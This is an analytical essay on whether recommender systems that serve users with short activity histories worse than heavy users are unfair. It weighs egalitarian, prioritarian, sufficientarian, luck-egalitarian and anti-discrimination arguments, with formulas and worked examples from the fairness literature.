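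The choice of measure can also affect which group looks better off. In *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025), one type of business made up 51.5% of a recommender's suggestions to active users of the review site Yelp and 37.4% of those to inactive users. The paper treats this as a problem for the active users, whose recommendations were less varied. Active users might therefore be better off in accuracy but worse off in variety.

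### Activity as a stand-in for hidden attributes

Services often do not know their users' race, income or religion, and many people prefer not to disclose them. Fu and colleagues therefore use activity, which any service can observe. They argue that economically disadvantaged people tend to buy less because their income and credit are limited. Xuan and colleagues suggest that inactive users may include many elderly people and others with limited digital skills. If so, a service could protect these groups by equalising quality across activity levels, without asking users about their age or income.

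Suppose 60% of low-income users and 40% of other users are data-poor, and average NDCG is 0.20 for data-poor users and 0.30 for data-rich users, regardless of income. Low-income users then average 0.24 and other users 0.26. Closing the gap between data-poor and data-rich users would also close the gap between income groups.

This works only if low-income users get worse recommendations because their records are short. If the system serves them worse than other people with equally long records, equalising quality across activity levels will not solve the problem. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a study of film and music recommendations in which quality differed between men and women, and the size of users' profiles did not explain the difference. A service might also raise the average for data-poor users by helping only the wealthier ones, such as well-off newcomers. Because it has no data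 on users' incomes, it could not detect this.

Even where activity is a good stand-in for income or age, the argument does not show that the gap between data-rich and data-poor users is unfair in itself. The unfairness would be between income or age groups, and a service that knew its users' incomes and ages could address it directly. The argument also gives no reason to help a data-poor user who belongs to no disadvantaged group.

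### Cold start and discrimination

Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that work on cold start is partly about treating new users and items fairly. They argue that it shares the "core logic of anti-discrimination". A system should select items for their usefulness to the user and ignore factors such as newness or popularity unless these bear on what the user needs, just as an employer should choose the applicant who would do the job best and ignore religion.

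As they state it, this principle is about items. A new song that would suit Ana may lose its place on her list to an older song that suits her less, only because nobody has played the new one yet. The musician loses out to a rival for a reason unrelated to the quality of the song. Users do not compete in this way, so if Eve gets a poor list, the system has not passed her over in favour of Ana. Ekstrand and colleagues recognise this difference elsewhere, noting that a recommender, unlike a system that approves loans, does not make decisions about its users. They call unequal quality "disparate effectiveness" to distinguish it from ordinary discrimination.

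A user's short record is also relevant in a way that an applicant's religion is not, since the system bases its predictions on the record. A closer comparison may be a bank that turns down people who have no credit history. The bank need not be prejudiced, because it lacks evidence about them. Still, one might think it should look for other evidence, such as on-time rent payments, before turning them down. By the same reasoning, a recommender's developers would owe data-poor users a reasonable effort to learn their tastes in other ways, but not necessarily equal results.

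Ekstrand and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the view that a short record justifies worse recommendations. They say that developers should generally expect less accurate recommendations for users with small profiles, and they consider comparing such users only with one another. But by the same reasoning, developers could compare documentary fans only with other documentary fans, and uniformly bad recommendations for all of them would count as fair. Ekstrand and colleagues find this hard to accept. Anyone who defends the gap in quality must therefore show not only that a short record predicts worse recommendations, but also why it justifies them better than a taste for documentaries would.

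### Quality-of-service harm

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn's fairness assessment tools, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocation harms occur when a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information, for example in hiring or lending. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds nothing. It defines unfairness by its impact on people, not by its causes or anyone's intentions. Unequal recommendation quality for data-rich and data-poor users therefore seems to be a quality-of-service harm, whether or not Li and colleagues are right that bias causes it.

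Read literally, though, the definition covers nearly every difference in quality. People with unusual tastes and people who share an account with their family would both suffer a quality-of-service harm. On any service, everyone except the best-served user would have a complaint. The concept is useful for describing the gap, but developers need a further principle to decide which differences they ought to correct.

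Microsoft uses a narrower definition. Its impact assessment template for AI systems has a quality-of-service goal, which applies when people "with different demographic characteristics" might have different experiences of a system. Developers use the template to identify demographic groups, including marginalised ones, that may need attention. Activity level is not a demographic characteristic, so a team whose recommender served light users badly could conclude that the goal did not apply, unless it had reason to think light users were, for instance, disproportionately old or poor. Microsoft also has a broader principle that AI systems should avoid affecting similar groups differently, but this leaves open whether data-rich and data-poor users are similar in the relevant sense.

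Studies of fairness to users of recommenders also often define groups by gender, age or occupation, as *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) notes. Li and colleagues (2022) explain that sensitive features are usually those people cannot freely choose, such as race, sex and age. Activity level is not freely chosen by someone who cannot afford to buy more, but it is by someone who has turned off tracking.

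## The view that poor service matters and the gap does not

Suppose again that a service recommends ten films to a light user and two of them are good. One could hold that this user has a complaint only if two good films out of ten is too few, regardless of how good other people's lists are. On this view, developers owe every user decent recommendations but don't have to make them equally good for everyone.

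This view and egalitarianism often lead to the same complaints, because when a gap is large, the worse-served users tend to get poor recommendations. The two views lead to different conclusions when a service gives everyone good but unequal recommendations, or when it gives everyone equally bad ones.

### Good recommendations are not used up

Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, point out that useful recommendations are mostly not subtractable, meaning that one person's use of them does not leave less for others. Fish in a lake are subtractable, since Ben cannot catch a fish that Ana has already caught. But if Ana gets a good film recommendation, Ben can still get an equally good one, even for the same film. Ekstrand and Pera therefore regard unequal quality as a symptom of the problem, which is that the system does not give some users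 good recommendations.

Some fairness methods treat the symptom by adding the gap to the quantity that the system minimises during training. Suppose data-rich users make up a share s of all users, and their average error E_r is lower than data-poor users' average error E_p. The system then minimises

sE_r + (1 − s)E_p + λ(E_p − E_r)

where λ sets the importance of the gap. The terms containing E_r add up to (s − λ)E_r. If λ is larger than s, the total therefore falls when data-rich users' error rises, even if nobody else benefits. With Li and colleagues' cut-off, which puts 5% of users in the data-rich group, any λ above 0.05 has this effect.

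Ekstrand and Pera warn that training of this kind can put users in competition with each other, and that one group's recommendations may get much worse as a result. They prefer to use training objectives that never count one user's gain as a loss, and to address the causes of poor service. Ekstrand and colleagues similarly reject deliberately corrupting a long-standing user's recommendations to match a newcomer's, which they think would arguably be unfair in itself.

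However, even if good recommendations for one user take nothing away from another, the resources for improving them often can't be used for both. An engineer who spends a month on features for heavy users cannot spend that month on newcomers. If a company devotes nearly all its effort to other people, a data-poor user could reasonably complain about how it divides a scarce resource.

### Where users do compete

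Some services recommend things in limited supply. An employer fills a vacancy with one applicant, a restaurant has a limited number of tables, and a person on a dating site can reply to only so many messages. If ten equally qualified people apply for a job, each has a 10% chance of getting it. If better recommendations lead ten more equally qualified people to apply, each applicant's chance falls to 5%. Data-rich job-seekers might then gain at the expense of data-poor ones.

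On a social network, users also compete for attention, because they supply the posts that the system recommends. Ekstrand and colleagues note that a provider who gets a place on a list keeps another provider off it. In all these cases, a person's prospects depend on how well the system serves their rivals, so the gap matters even to someone who sees no value in equality itself.

A service can also create competition by guaranteeing exposure to items. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, model a system that recommends one item to each user. If w_ij is the value of item j to user i, and ρ_ij is the probability that the system recommends it, the user's score is

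U_i = Σ_j ρ_ij w_ij / max_j w_ij

A user's score is the expected value of the recommendation divided by the value of the user's favourite item. The system is designed to make the lowest user score as high as possible. Without guarantees for items, it can do this by recommending each user's favourite, which gives every user a score of 1.

Suppose there are two films, and everyone values the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. To treat the films equally, the system must recommend each of them half the time, and every user's score falls to 0.56. If half the users had the opposite tastes, the system could recommend each film to the people who prefer it, and nobody's score would fall.

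In theory, such guarantees can be especially bad for data-poor users. Greenwood and colleagues show that, in the worst case, people whose tastes the system cannot estimate get the items that users in general like least. In their trial recommender for new research papers, users with little data did get poor recommendations, but on average the guarantees did not make this problem worse.

### Five ways to rank the same outcomes

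Someone who thinks the gap is unimportant needs another way to compare outcomes. A hypothetical film service has three versions, all with the same users, half of them less active and half more active. In each version, everyone in the same half gets the same number of good films in a list of ten.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good films, less active half | 4 | 5 | 2 | |
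| Good films, more active half | 4 | 6 | 10 | |
| Equality: gap between halves | 0 | 1 | 8 | A, B, C |
| Total quality: average | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | C, B, A |
| Maximin: worse-off half's number | 4 | 5 | 2 | B, A, C |
| Priority: average square root | 2.00 | 2.34 | 2.29 | B, C, A |
| Sufficiency: share of users with at least 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% | A and B tie, then C |

Each of the five principles ranks the versions in a different order. Equality is the only one that ranks version A first without a tie, even though everyone gets more good films in version B.

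Priority means that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The square root in the table has this effect, since going from two good films to three adds 0.32, while going from nine to ten adds 0.16. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit notes that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, under priority, unlike equality, a person with a poor list has a stronger claim to help because the list is poor, whether or not anyone has a better one. Parfit leaves the amount of extra weight to judgement. A very small amount would put version C first, as total quality does, while a very large amount would give the same order as maximin.

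Parfit also assumes that each unit in such examples is an equally large benefit for whoever receives it. Good films probably do not meet this condition, because someone may watch the first one on a list that evening and leave the tenth unwatched. If so, the less active half would gain much more than the more active half would lose if version B replaced version C. Someone who cared only about the total benefit could then choose B without giving priority to the worse-off.

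Sufficiency is the view that what matters is whether people have enough. Its best-known defender, Harry Frankfurt, argues in *On Inequality* that differences in wealth would be "of no special or deliberate concern" as long as nobody was short of money. Frankfurt is writing about income and wealth, but one could say the same about recommendations. If four good films are enough, versions A and B are equally acceptable, although everyone does better in B. Someone who applies this standard to a recommender therefore needs another reason, such as raising total quality, to keep improving it once everyone has enough.

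Maximin is associated with John Rawls, who thought inequalities in a society were just only if they benefited its worst-off members. It is hard to apply to a single product because Rawls's principle concerns people's prospects over their whole lives, and the person with the worst film recommendations may be well off in every other way. Giving priority to the worse off raises the same problem. Parfit considers whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, those who are worse off at the time, or those with the most urgent needs. If whole lives are what matter, a short viewing history gives a person no special claim to better recommendations.

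Maximin also works badly with the usual measures. In a leave-one-out test, the worst-off individual scores 0 with any realistic recommender, so good and bad systems tie under maximin. Researchers can apply it to groups instead, but the result then depends on how they draw the groups. And maximin would require a developer to give up large improvements for nearly everyone to secure a tiny one for the worst-served group, however small that group is.

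### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making better-off people worse off without benefiting the worse-off. Suppose a fault in version B removes one good film from each heavy user's list, so that everyone has five. This closes the gap without benefiting anyone. According to Parfit, anyone who believes that inequality is bad in itself must consider such a change better in one way. His own, more extreme example is blinding everyone who can see, which would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people. He calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

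The objection is that levelling down is not good in any way, not even in a way that other considerations outweigh. It applies even to egalitarians who would not want to blind anybody. Most egalitarians also care about how well people fare overall. In another of Parfit's examples, such egalitarians would choose an outcome with half the people at 199 and half at 200 over one with everyone at 150, but would choose everyone at 150 over half at 101 and half at 200.

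Some egalitarians avoid the objection because they think inequality is unjust only when it results from wrongdoing. On this view, worse-off people may have a claim to be as well off as others, but no claim that anyone should make the others worse off. Researchers who think the quality gap is unfair could take this position, but only about the part of the gap that someone could have prevented.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in work on fair algorithms. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can first reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying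 some white patients as low risk, but this only makes the system miss more of their cancers.

Standard fairness software tends to improve results for the worse-off group and worsen them for the better-off group. It looks for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups equally, and changing borderline cases in both groups usually reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues found both effects when they ran the introductory example from the Fairlearn toolkit on census data. They call the general pattern "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers seldom choose it deliberately.

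The philosopher Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* contains perhaps the strongest egalitarian reply. Temkin thinks the objection relies on a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone in some respect. His counterexample is an afterlife in which saints and sinners get what they deserve. Making the sinners happier than the saints need not harm anyone, yet many people would think the new situation worse in one respect, because it is less just. If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, inequality may be one reason why.

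Following an argument by Ingmar Persson, Temkin adds that priority also conflicts with the thinking behind the Slogan. If the same benefit does more good when it goes to a worse-off person, the extra good is not an extra benefit to anyone. So someone who rejects equality because they think only effects on people can matter should have doubts about priority too. Temkin accepts that blinding everyone to make them equal would be terrible overall, but he holds that equality still matters to some extent.

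Parfit (2012) thinks we should reject a moral theory if it makes implausible claims about which facts make an outcome better or worse, so he is not satisfied by the reply that levelling down is always worse all things considered.

Both philosophers would tell a developer not to sabotage heavy users' recommendations, but their disagreement could matter when deciding whether to release an update that raises heavy users from six good films to nine and leaves light users at five. The update is an improvement by the standards of priority and total quality, but makes no difference under maximin or sufficiency. A moderate egalitarian would have some reason not to release it, although the benefit to heavy users might outweigh that reason. If the engineers could have spent the same time on light users' lists, priority would also count against building the update instead.

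Another defence of equality, which Mittelstadt and colleagues quote from Kuppler and colleagues, is that there is "no obvious reason" why some individuals should deserve or need more prediction errors than others. This seems right, but it is a reason to reduce errors for the people who get the most, not to add errors for everyone else.

Levelling down can sometimes help bring about something better. Benton County in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered the state's marriage law, to hasten the extension of marriage to same-sex couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly lower a model's performance for its main customers, so that the company could not profitably sell it until it worked for everyone. They also think taking away an entrenched advantage can be justified where a good is scarce, as when colleges divide a sports budget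 between men's and women's teams. On these grounds, a job service might stop giving data-rich users early notice of vacancies.

### What developers would do

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality requirements with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set standard. Under their proposal, developers may lower one group's performance only if this is necessary to improve another's. In a test on census data, raising the required minimum improved the worse-off group's rate until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. However, the resulting models were usually less accurate overall than models that reached the same level of equality by the standard method.

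A minimum standard of quality is harder to guarantee for recommenders than for cancer screening systems. Developers can make a screening system catch as many cancers as they choose if they accept enough false alarms. Recommenders have no comparable setting that puts better films in a data-poor user's top ten, so a minimum may be impossible to meet with the available data and methods.

Developers who cannot impose a minimum standard have to find out why some people get poor recommendations. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a study by Mehrotra and colleagues in which a search engine satisfied older users better than younger ones. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared similar queries, which showed that younger users made requests that were harder to satisfy. Ekstrand and colleagues do not think this excuses the worse service, but engineers can use the finding to decide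 which queries to work on. In other cases, the measurement may be wrong. If two groups are equally satisfied but click at different rates, a measure based on clicks will show a gap in satisfaction that does not exist.

The remedy may have little to do with the recommendation algorithm. Ekstrand and Pera imagine a music service that works badly in one region because its descriptions of local songs are poor. Better descriptions would help those listeners without harming anyone else. A company can also build a separate service for people its main one serves poorly, as Spotify did for children.

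Developers would also report the quality that the worst-served groups receive, preferably next to the figures for everyone else, instead of only the gap. If a team published only the gap, a change from version B to version A would look like progress even though it made recommendations worse for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues still consider gaps useful as a warning that a system may be harming some people. A gap can also show that better recommendations are possible, at least for users with longer records.

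### Where the minimum should lie

The minimum acceptable quality of recommendations cannot be derived mathematically, and Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the choice to discussion of the harms in each setting. A higher minimum seems appropriate for a job service than for a film service, because someone who never sees a suitable vacancy may lose far more than someone who watches a dull film.

One possible minimum is the quality of a list of popular items. A service can show that list to anyone, so it has little excuse for giving a data-poor user something worse. But such a list may be useless to a person with unusual tastes, and a user could reasonably expect more from a service that advertises personal recommendations. A more demanding standard would be the best quality that any affordable method achieves for people with equally short records. This would hold developers responsible for what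 they can change, but it would permit very poor recommendations where no good method exists.

*Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) describes Frankfurt's own standard for having enough as reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. Someone who rents a film every other month may be content with well-known titles, while an enthusiast may find the same list worthless. A single minimum score for all users would miss this difference. It could also be technically impossible to meet. For example, a minimum F1 of 20% is unattainable for a user with only one test item.

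A sharp minimum also creates a problem if the aim is to get as many users as possible up to it. If the minimum is four good films, a developer with this aim should help users who have three before users who have none, because users with three are easier to bring up to four. Giving priority to the worst served of those below the minimum would avoid this, and the minimum would then mainly mark where the duty to help ends.

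Finally, what people regard as enough may depend on what others have. Recommendations that satisfied someone last year may seem poor once a friend on the same service starts getting much better ones. If that disappointment is reasonable, the minimum acceptable quality rises with the quality the best-served users receive, so the gap matters indirectly.

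## The view that the gap is not a fairness problem

One can accept that data-poor users get bad recommendations, and worse ones than other people get, and still deny that this is unfair. On this view, a service may have business reasons to improve the recommendations, but the users are not entitled to better ones. Recommender researchers seldom defend this position outright, though Rampisela and colleagues come close when they list the amount of past interaction among the differences that can justify unequal treatment. Most of the arguments for it have to come from work on other subjects.

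### Rewarding people who supply more data

Heavy users supply most of the data that a recommender learns from, and other people benefit from it. In the invented film service, Ben benefited from Ana's and Dev's longer records, so perhaps Ana and Dev should get something in return. One of the four concepts of fairness that Ekstrand and colleagues take from Moulin is "reward", which justifies unequal shares by unequal contributions, as when a firm pays larger bonuses to employees who bring in more money.

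In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2023) express a similar idea mathematically. They study hospitals, companies and other organisations that build a prediction model together because each has too little data to build a good one alone. The participants' error rates can differ, and Donahue and Kleinberg define two ideals for how these rates should compare.

Egalitarian fairness is the aim that people who share a model should have similar error rates, however much data each supplied. If err_i is participant i's error, a group satisfies λ-egalitarian fairness when, for every pair of participants i and j,

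err_i / err_j ≤ λ

If λ is 1, everyone has the same error. If λ is 2, nobody's error is more than twice anyone else's.

Proportional fairness is the aim that those who supply more data should have correspondingly lower error. In exact proportion, a participant with three times as much data has a third of the error. The same ratio would hold if nobody shared any data, so exact proportionality means that sharing cuts everyone's error by the same factor. If participant i has n_i data points and participant j has at least as many, α-proportional fairness requires

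err_i ≤ α × (n_j / n_i) × err_j

When α is below 1, the smaller contributor does better than exact proportionality would imply.

Donahue and Kleinberg use two imaginary hospitals to show when each ideal might be suitable. Hospital A has less data than hospital B. If A is smaller and poorer, it seems reasonable to aim for similar error rates. If the two have similar resources but A has put less effort into collecting data, it seems reasonable to reward B. Donahue and Kleinberg endorse neither ideal and call their paper "primarily analytical rather than prescriptive".

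The argument that heavy film viewers deserve better lists is therefore a reconstruction, based on comparing them to the hospital that made the effort. The formula gives this argument little support. It limits how much worse off the smaller contributor can be, but does not require the larger contributor to be better off. Two participants with equal error rates satisfy it with α = 1, however much data each supplied. The limit is also very loose for recommenders. The most active quarter of MovieLens users have about twelve times as many ratings as the least active quarter. If 20% of the films on heavy users' lists were bad choices, exact proportionality would allow 240% on light users' lists, so even a list made up entirely of bad choices would satisfy it.

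Watching films is also probably not the kind of contribution that makes someone deserve a share of the benefits. Hospital B spent money to collect data, whereas Ana watched films because she enjoyed them. A defender could reply that people sometimes deserve a share of benefits they produce by accident.

A more serious problem is that the quality gap does not track how much people's data helps others. The system serves Ana well mainly because it has a lot of data about her, not because her data helped Ben. Suppose someone has watched 400 Estonian documentaries that nobody else on the service watches. A content-based system could use that history to recommend similar documentaries to that person, even though it does almost nothing for other users. A newcomer who plays one little-known film may give the system more new information than a heavy user who plays another blockbuster. To reward contribution,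 a service would have to estimate how much each person's data improves other people's recommendations. It could then reward people with a discount rather than better recommendations.

### Paying users and frequent users

Paying for a service is a more familiar way for users to contribute than supplying data. Rampisela (2025) reports in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that Deldjoo and colleagues argue that paying users should get better recommendations than non-paying users. The claim apparently goes back to *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy*, where Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2019) write more cautiously that it "might be more fair" to give paying users better recommendations. They use this as an example of how fairness can mean distributing benefits by "merits and needs" instead of equally.

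Their method lets a designer choose what share of the good recommendations each group should get, and then measures how far a system departs from it. If p is a group's actual share and f its target share, unfairness with the setting they use is

½ × (sum over groups of p²/f − 1)

In their example, three users have free accounts and three have premium accounts. The table shows how many relevant items two of the recommenders put on each group's lists, and how unfair each recommender is when measured against two targets. A score of zero means completely fair.

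| | Relevant items, free users | Relevant items, premium users | Unfairness if the target is equal shares | Unfairness if premium users should get twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.080 | 0.0025 |
| Recommender 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.0078 | 0.0244 |

Recommender 2 gives five of the six users more relevant items than Recommender 0 does, and gives none of them fewer. But if fairness means that premium users get twice as much as free users, Recommender 2 counts as about ten times as unfair as Recommender 0. Deldjoo and colleagues take their results as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it is hard to see why premium users, whose own lists have improved, could complain that free users' lists have improved more. The levelling-down objection therefore applies to any fixed ratio between the groups, not only to equality.

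Deldjoo and colleagues say that a business owner may want to give more engaged users better recommendations than less engaged ones, "or vice versa", but they do not argue for favouring data-rich users.

The case for giving paying users better recommendations is strongest when the service advertises them as part of the premium account. Premium customers can then complain if they do not get what they bought. But this does not justify a gap between data-rich and data-poor customers who pay the same price. On a film service with a flat monthly fee, someone who watches one film a month pays thirty times as much per film as someone who watches one every night. If payment gives people a claim to good recommendations, the light user's claim is at least as strong. The argument from payment fits a free service funded by advertising better, because heavy users see more adverts and so bring in more revenue.

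Ekstrand and colleagues' list also includes "fitness", the principle that goods should go to those who can best use or appreciate them. Someone who chooses a film every night can benefit more often from better recommendations than someone who chooses one a month. This could be a reason to spend scarce engineering time on heavy users. But a light user may get more out of each good recommendation, since a heavy user probably knows the catalogue well enough to find something without help.

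### Inequalities that people choose

According to luck egalitarianism, inequality is unjust when it results from bad luck, but not when it results from people's own choices. In *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013), Knight traces the view to Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, although Dworkin denied holding it. Dworkin distinguishes option luck, which is how a gamble turns out for someone who could have declined it, from brute luck, such as a meteorite strike. He thinks equality requires helping victims of bad brute luck but not people who lose a fair gamble. Cohen writes that "genuine choice excuses otherwise unacceptable inequalities". In *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), Arneson describes the ideal as a society in which people's life prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are responsible.

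The argument might apply to recommenders as follows, though this is again a reconstruction. Two people with the same opportunities join a music service. One leaves tracking on, while the other turns it off, knowing that the recommendations will be worse. The second person has given up some quality for privacy and could not reasonably demand both. Someone who rarely uses the service because they prefer hiking to music has no grounds for complaint either.

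By the same reasoning, the gap is unjust when people have little data through no choice of their own, for example because they cannot afford to make more purchases. The argument therefore justifies only part of the gap, and the size of that part depends on why people have little data. It also stretches the theory, since Arneson's ideal concerns life prospects, which a list of recommended songs hardly affects.

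Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term "luck egalitarianism" in an influential critique, objects that the view is too harsh. If an uninsured driver crashes through carelessness and is badly injured, luck egalitarianism seems to give no reason to help, because the injury results from a risk the driver chose to take. Similarly, a person who has turned off tracking on a job site may later lose their job and miss suitable vacancies for months. Having once changed a privacy setting seems a poor reason to leave them without help. According to Knight, a common response is to add a minimum below which nobody may fall, even through their own fault. Data-poor users would then have a claim to decent recommendations, but those who chose to supply little data would have no claim to equal ones.

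Anderson's second example is people who give up paid work to care for children or sick relatives. Luck egalitarianism seems to treat their poverty as chosen. Several writers reply that such people, who are mostly women, did not have the same options as everyone else, because a sexist division of labour left them with much of the caring. This reply matters for recommenders too, because someone who stops using a job site for three years to look after a parent has made a choice that perhaps should not count against them.

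Anderson also thinks it disrespectful for a state to investigate how far people are to blame for their disadvantages. A service would face a similar difficulty if it tried to find out which users had chosen to have short records. It would have to ask people why they supply so little data, and some of them supply little because they do not want the company to know about their lives.

Even if someone is fully responsible for a choice, we still have to decide how much they should lose because of it. A driver who parks illegally should perhaps pay a fine, but should not lose the car. Elford takes from Olsaretti the idea that luck egalitarians need a separate "principle of stakes", which specifies what people should gain or lose as a result of their choices. This principle is probably the best reply to the argument from responsibility. A user who turns off tracking can hardly object to losing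 recommendations that only tracking makes possible. But if the company could produce a much better list from the data the user still shares, and does not bother to, the user's choice does not excuse the worse list.

California's privacy law forbids businesses from giving people a different quality of service because they have used their privacy rights, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). However, a business may offer a difference in service if it is "reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data" and the business can estimate that value in good faith, according to Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices*. It is less clear how these rules apply to a recommender that gets worse after a user deletes their history, since the company may be running the same software for everyone.

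In *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, Eyal rejects the argument's main premise, holding that a disadvantage can be unjust even if the person freely chose to risk it. This might apply to users who turn off tracking to protect their privacy. They choose freely, but they do nothing wrong, and arguably they should not get worse recommendations because of it.

### Discrimination and social groups

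A third argument is that the worst kinds of unequal treatment involve discrimination, and that data-poor users are not a group that anyone can discriminate against. On a simple definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, to discriminate against people is to disadvantage them because of a trait they have. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that the trait must be socially salient, meaning that it affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race, sex and religion, unlike eye colour and star sign, are salient in this sense because they have long affected hiring, trade, policing and politics.

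Having few recorded clicks seems more like eye colour. Other people cannot see it, employers and neighbours do not react to it, and most data-poor users do not know they belong to the group. Lippert-Rasmussen's account therefore implies that a film service does not discriminate against these users when it serves them worse, although he does not apply the account to recommenders himself. The account would also explain why some differences in quality are not objectionable, which Fairlearn's broad definition of quality-of-service harm does not explain.

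LinkedIn draws a similar distinction in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), where Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues divide fairness into equal AI treatment, a requirement on the model, and product equity, which concerns how the whole product affects different groups. Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women for a job, and 20% of the people with the right skills are women. The model can meet the equal treatment requirement if it predicts qualifications equally well for men and women. Prompting the recruiter to search more widely, so that more women appear, is a matter of product equity.

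LinkedIn's standard for equal treatment depends on whether the model is allocating something scarce. When it is, as when it ranks candidates for a recruiter, people with the same score should be equally likely to turn out to be suitable, whichever demographic group they belong to. When it isn't, as when members browse recommended jobs, LinkedIn checks whether the quality each demographic group receives meets an absolute minimum. This resembles the view that poor service matters but the gap in quality does not.

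Both requirements cover only demographic groups. When a model performs badly for some other group, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write, the standard approach is to add group membership to the model's inputs. Poor recommendations for light users would then be an ordinary engineering problem. But LinkedIn's researchers do see a fairness concern when the inactive members are the ones being recommended to others. They accept the criticism that a well-qualified member could get a low score only because their group rarely used the site in the past. They suggest using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who might be qualified but whom the model has too little data about. They class this as product equity, so members with little data can have a claim on the company even if the model treats them equally in LinkedIn's sense.

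Philosophers also disagree about whether discrimination requires a salient group. A restaurant that refuses to serve Scorpios seems to discriminate against them. Thomsen argues that some discrimination is objectionable even when it is not part of a wider pattern. Eidelson warns that people who narrow the definition to exclude acts they consider harmless may assume the moral conclusion they should be arguing for. Some legal definitions are also open-ended. The European Convention on Human Rights, as quoted in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, ends its list of forbidden grounds with "other status". However, this clause applies only to the rights in the Convention, which do not include a right to good film recommendations.

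Without the salience requirement, a defender of the gap could still say that a short record is relevant to predicting someone's taste, while a star sign is irrelevant to serving someone dinner. But relevance does not always excuse unequal treatment. A restaurant owner with racist customers may lose money by hiring Black waiters, which makes race relevant to profit, but refusing to hire them is still discrimination.

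The argument's main weakness is that discrimination is only one kind of unfairness. A teacher who marks half the essays carefully and skims the rest treats some pupils unfairly, even if the split has nothing to do with race or sex. Lippert-Rasmussen's account can show at most that the quality gap is not discrimination in his sense.

The gap could also involve indirect discrimination, in which a rule that does not mention a salient group still puts its members at a disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who hires only people with a high-school diploma where fewer Black people than white people have one. If data-poor users are disproportionately old or poor, a recommender could disadvantage those groups in the same way. Data-poverty itself could also become salient if people with thin records got worse job recommendations, loan offers and housing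 listings, because it would then affect their treatment in many areas of life, as religion has.

### Helped less, but not harmed

Suppose that without a recommender, Ben would find two good films in an evening's browsing and Ana would find three. With it, Ben finds four and Ana finds eight. The gap between them has grown from one film to four, but one could say that the service has only helped Ben less than it has helped Ana, and has not harmed him. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it has some force, because a company that offers people a free benefit does not usually owe everyone an equally large one.

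But people can distribute benefits unfairly. If a parent gives one child a bicycle and the other a pencil, the second child is better off than with nothing and still has a complaint. Philosophers of discrimination discuss a case in which a sexist manager fires a woman, blames her performance, and nobody ever learns the real reason. She then finds a better-paid job. Many people think the manager wronged her even though she ended up better off. Both cases differ somewhat from a recommender, because parents owe their children equal concern and the manager acted on a contemptible motive, whereas a film service may have no special duty to its users and no motive for serving some of them worse. Still, the cases show that a defender of the gap must do more than show that nobody ended up worse off.

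It is also unclear why the comparison should be with no recommender at all. In a catalogue of ten thousand films, a person with neither recommendations nor a list of popular titles might find almost nothing, so even a very poor recommender would pass the test. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a more demanding comparison for models that use personal characteristics such as age, sex or HIV status. They think that people who report personal data should get more accurate predictions in return, and they call this principle fair use. If R_g(h) is the error rate of group g with model h, the principle requires

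R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k)

Here h_g is the model with group g's own characteristics filled in, h₀ is a generic model trained without those characteristics, and h_k is the same model as h_g but with the characteristics of any other group k filled in. Every group should do at least as well as it would by withholding its data or by lying about it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that personalisation often fails this test in medicine. When they added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea, the overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

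Their study concerns personal characteristics, not interaction counts, but the idea also applies to recommenders. A recommender's generic model could be a list of popular items. If a data-poor user lets a company record everything they watch and gets a list no better than the popular one, they have given up some privacy for nothing. But the principle does not require equal gains, so a service could satisfy it while helping heavy users far more. Suriyakumar and colleagues also criticise fairness methods that level down. They describe their conditions as minimal, so a user whose recommendations meet those conditions could still have some other complaint.

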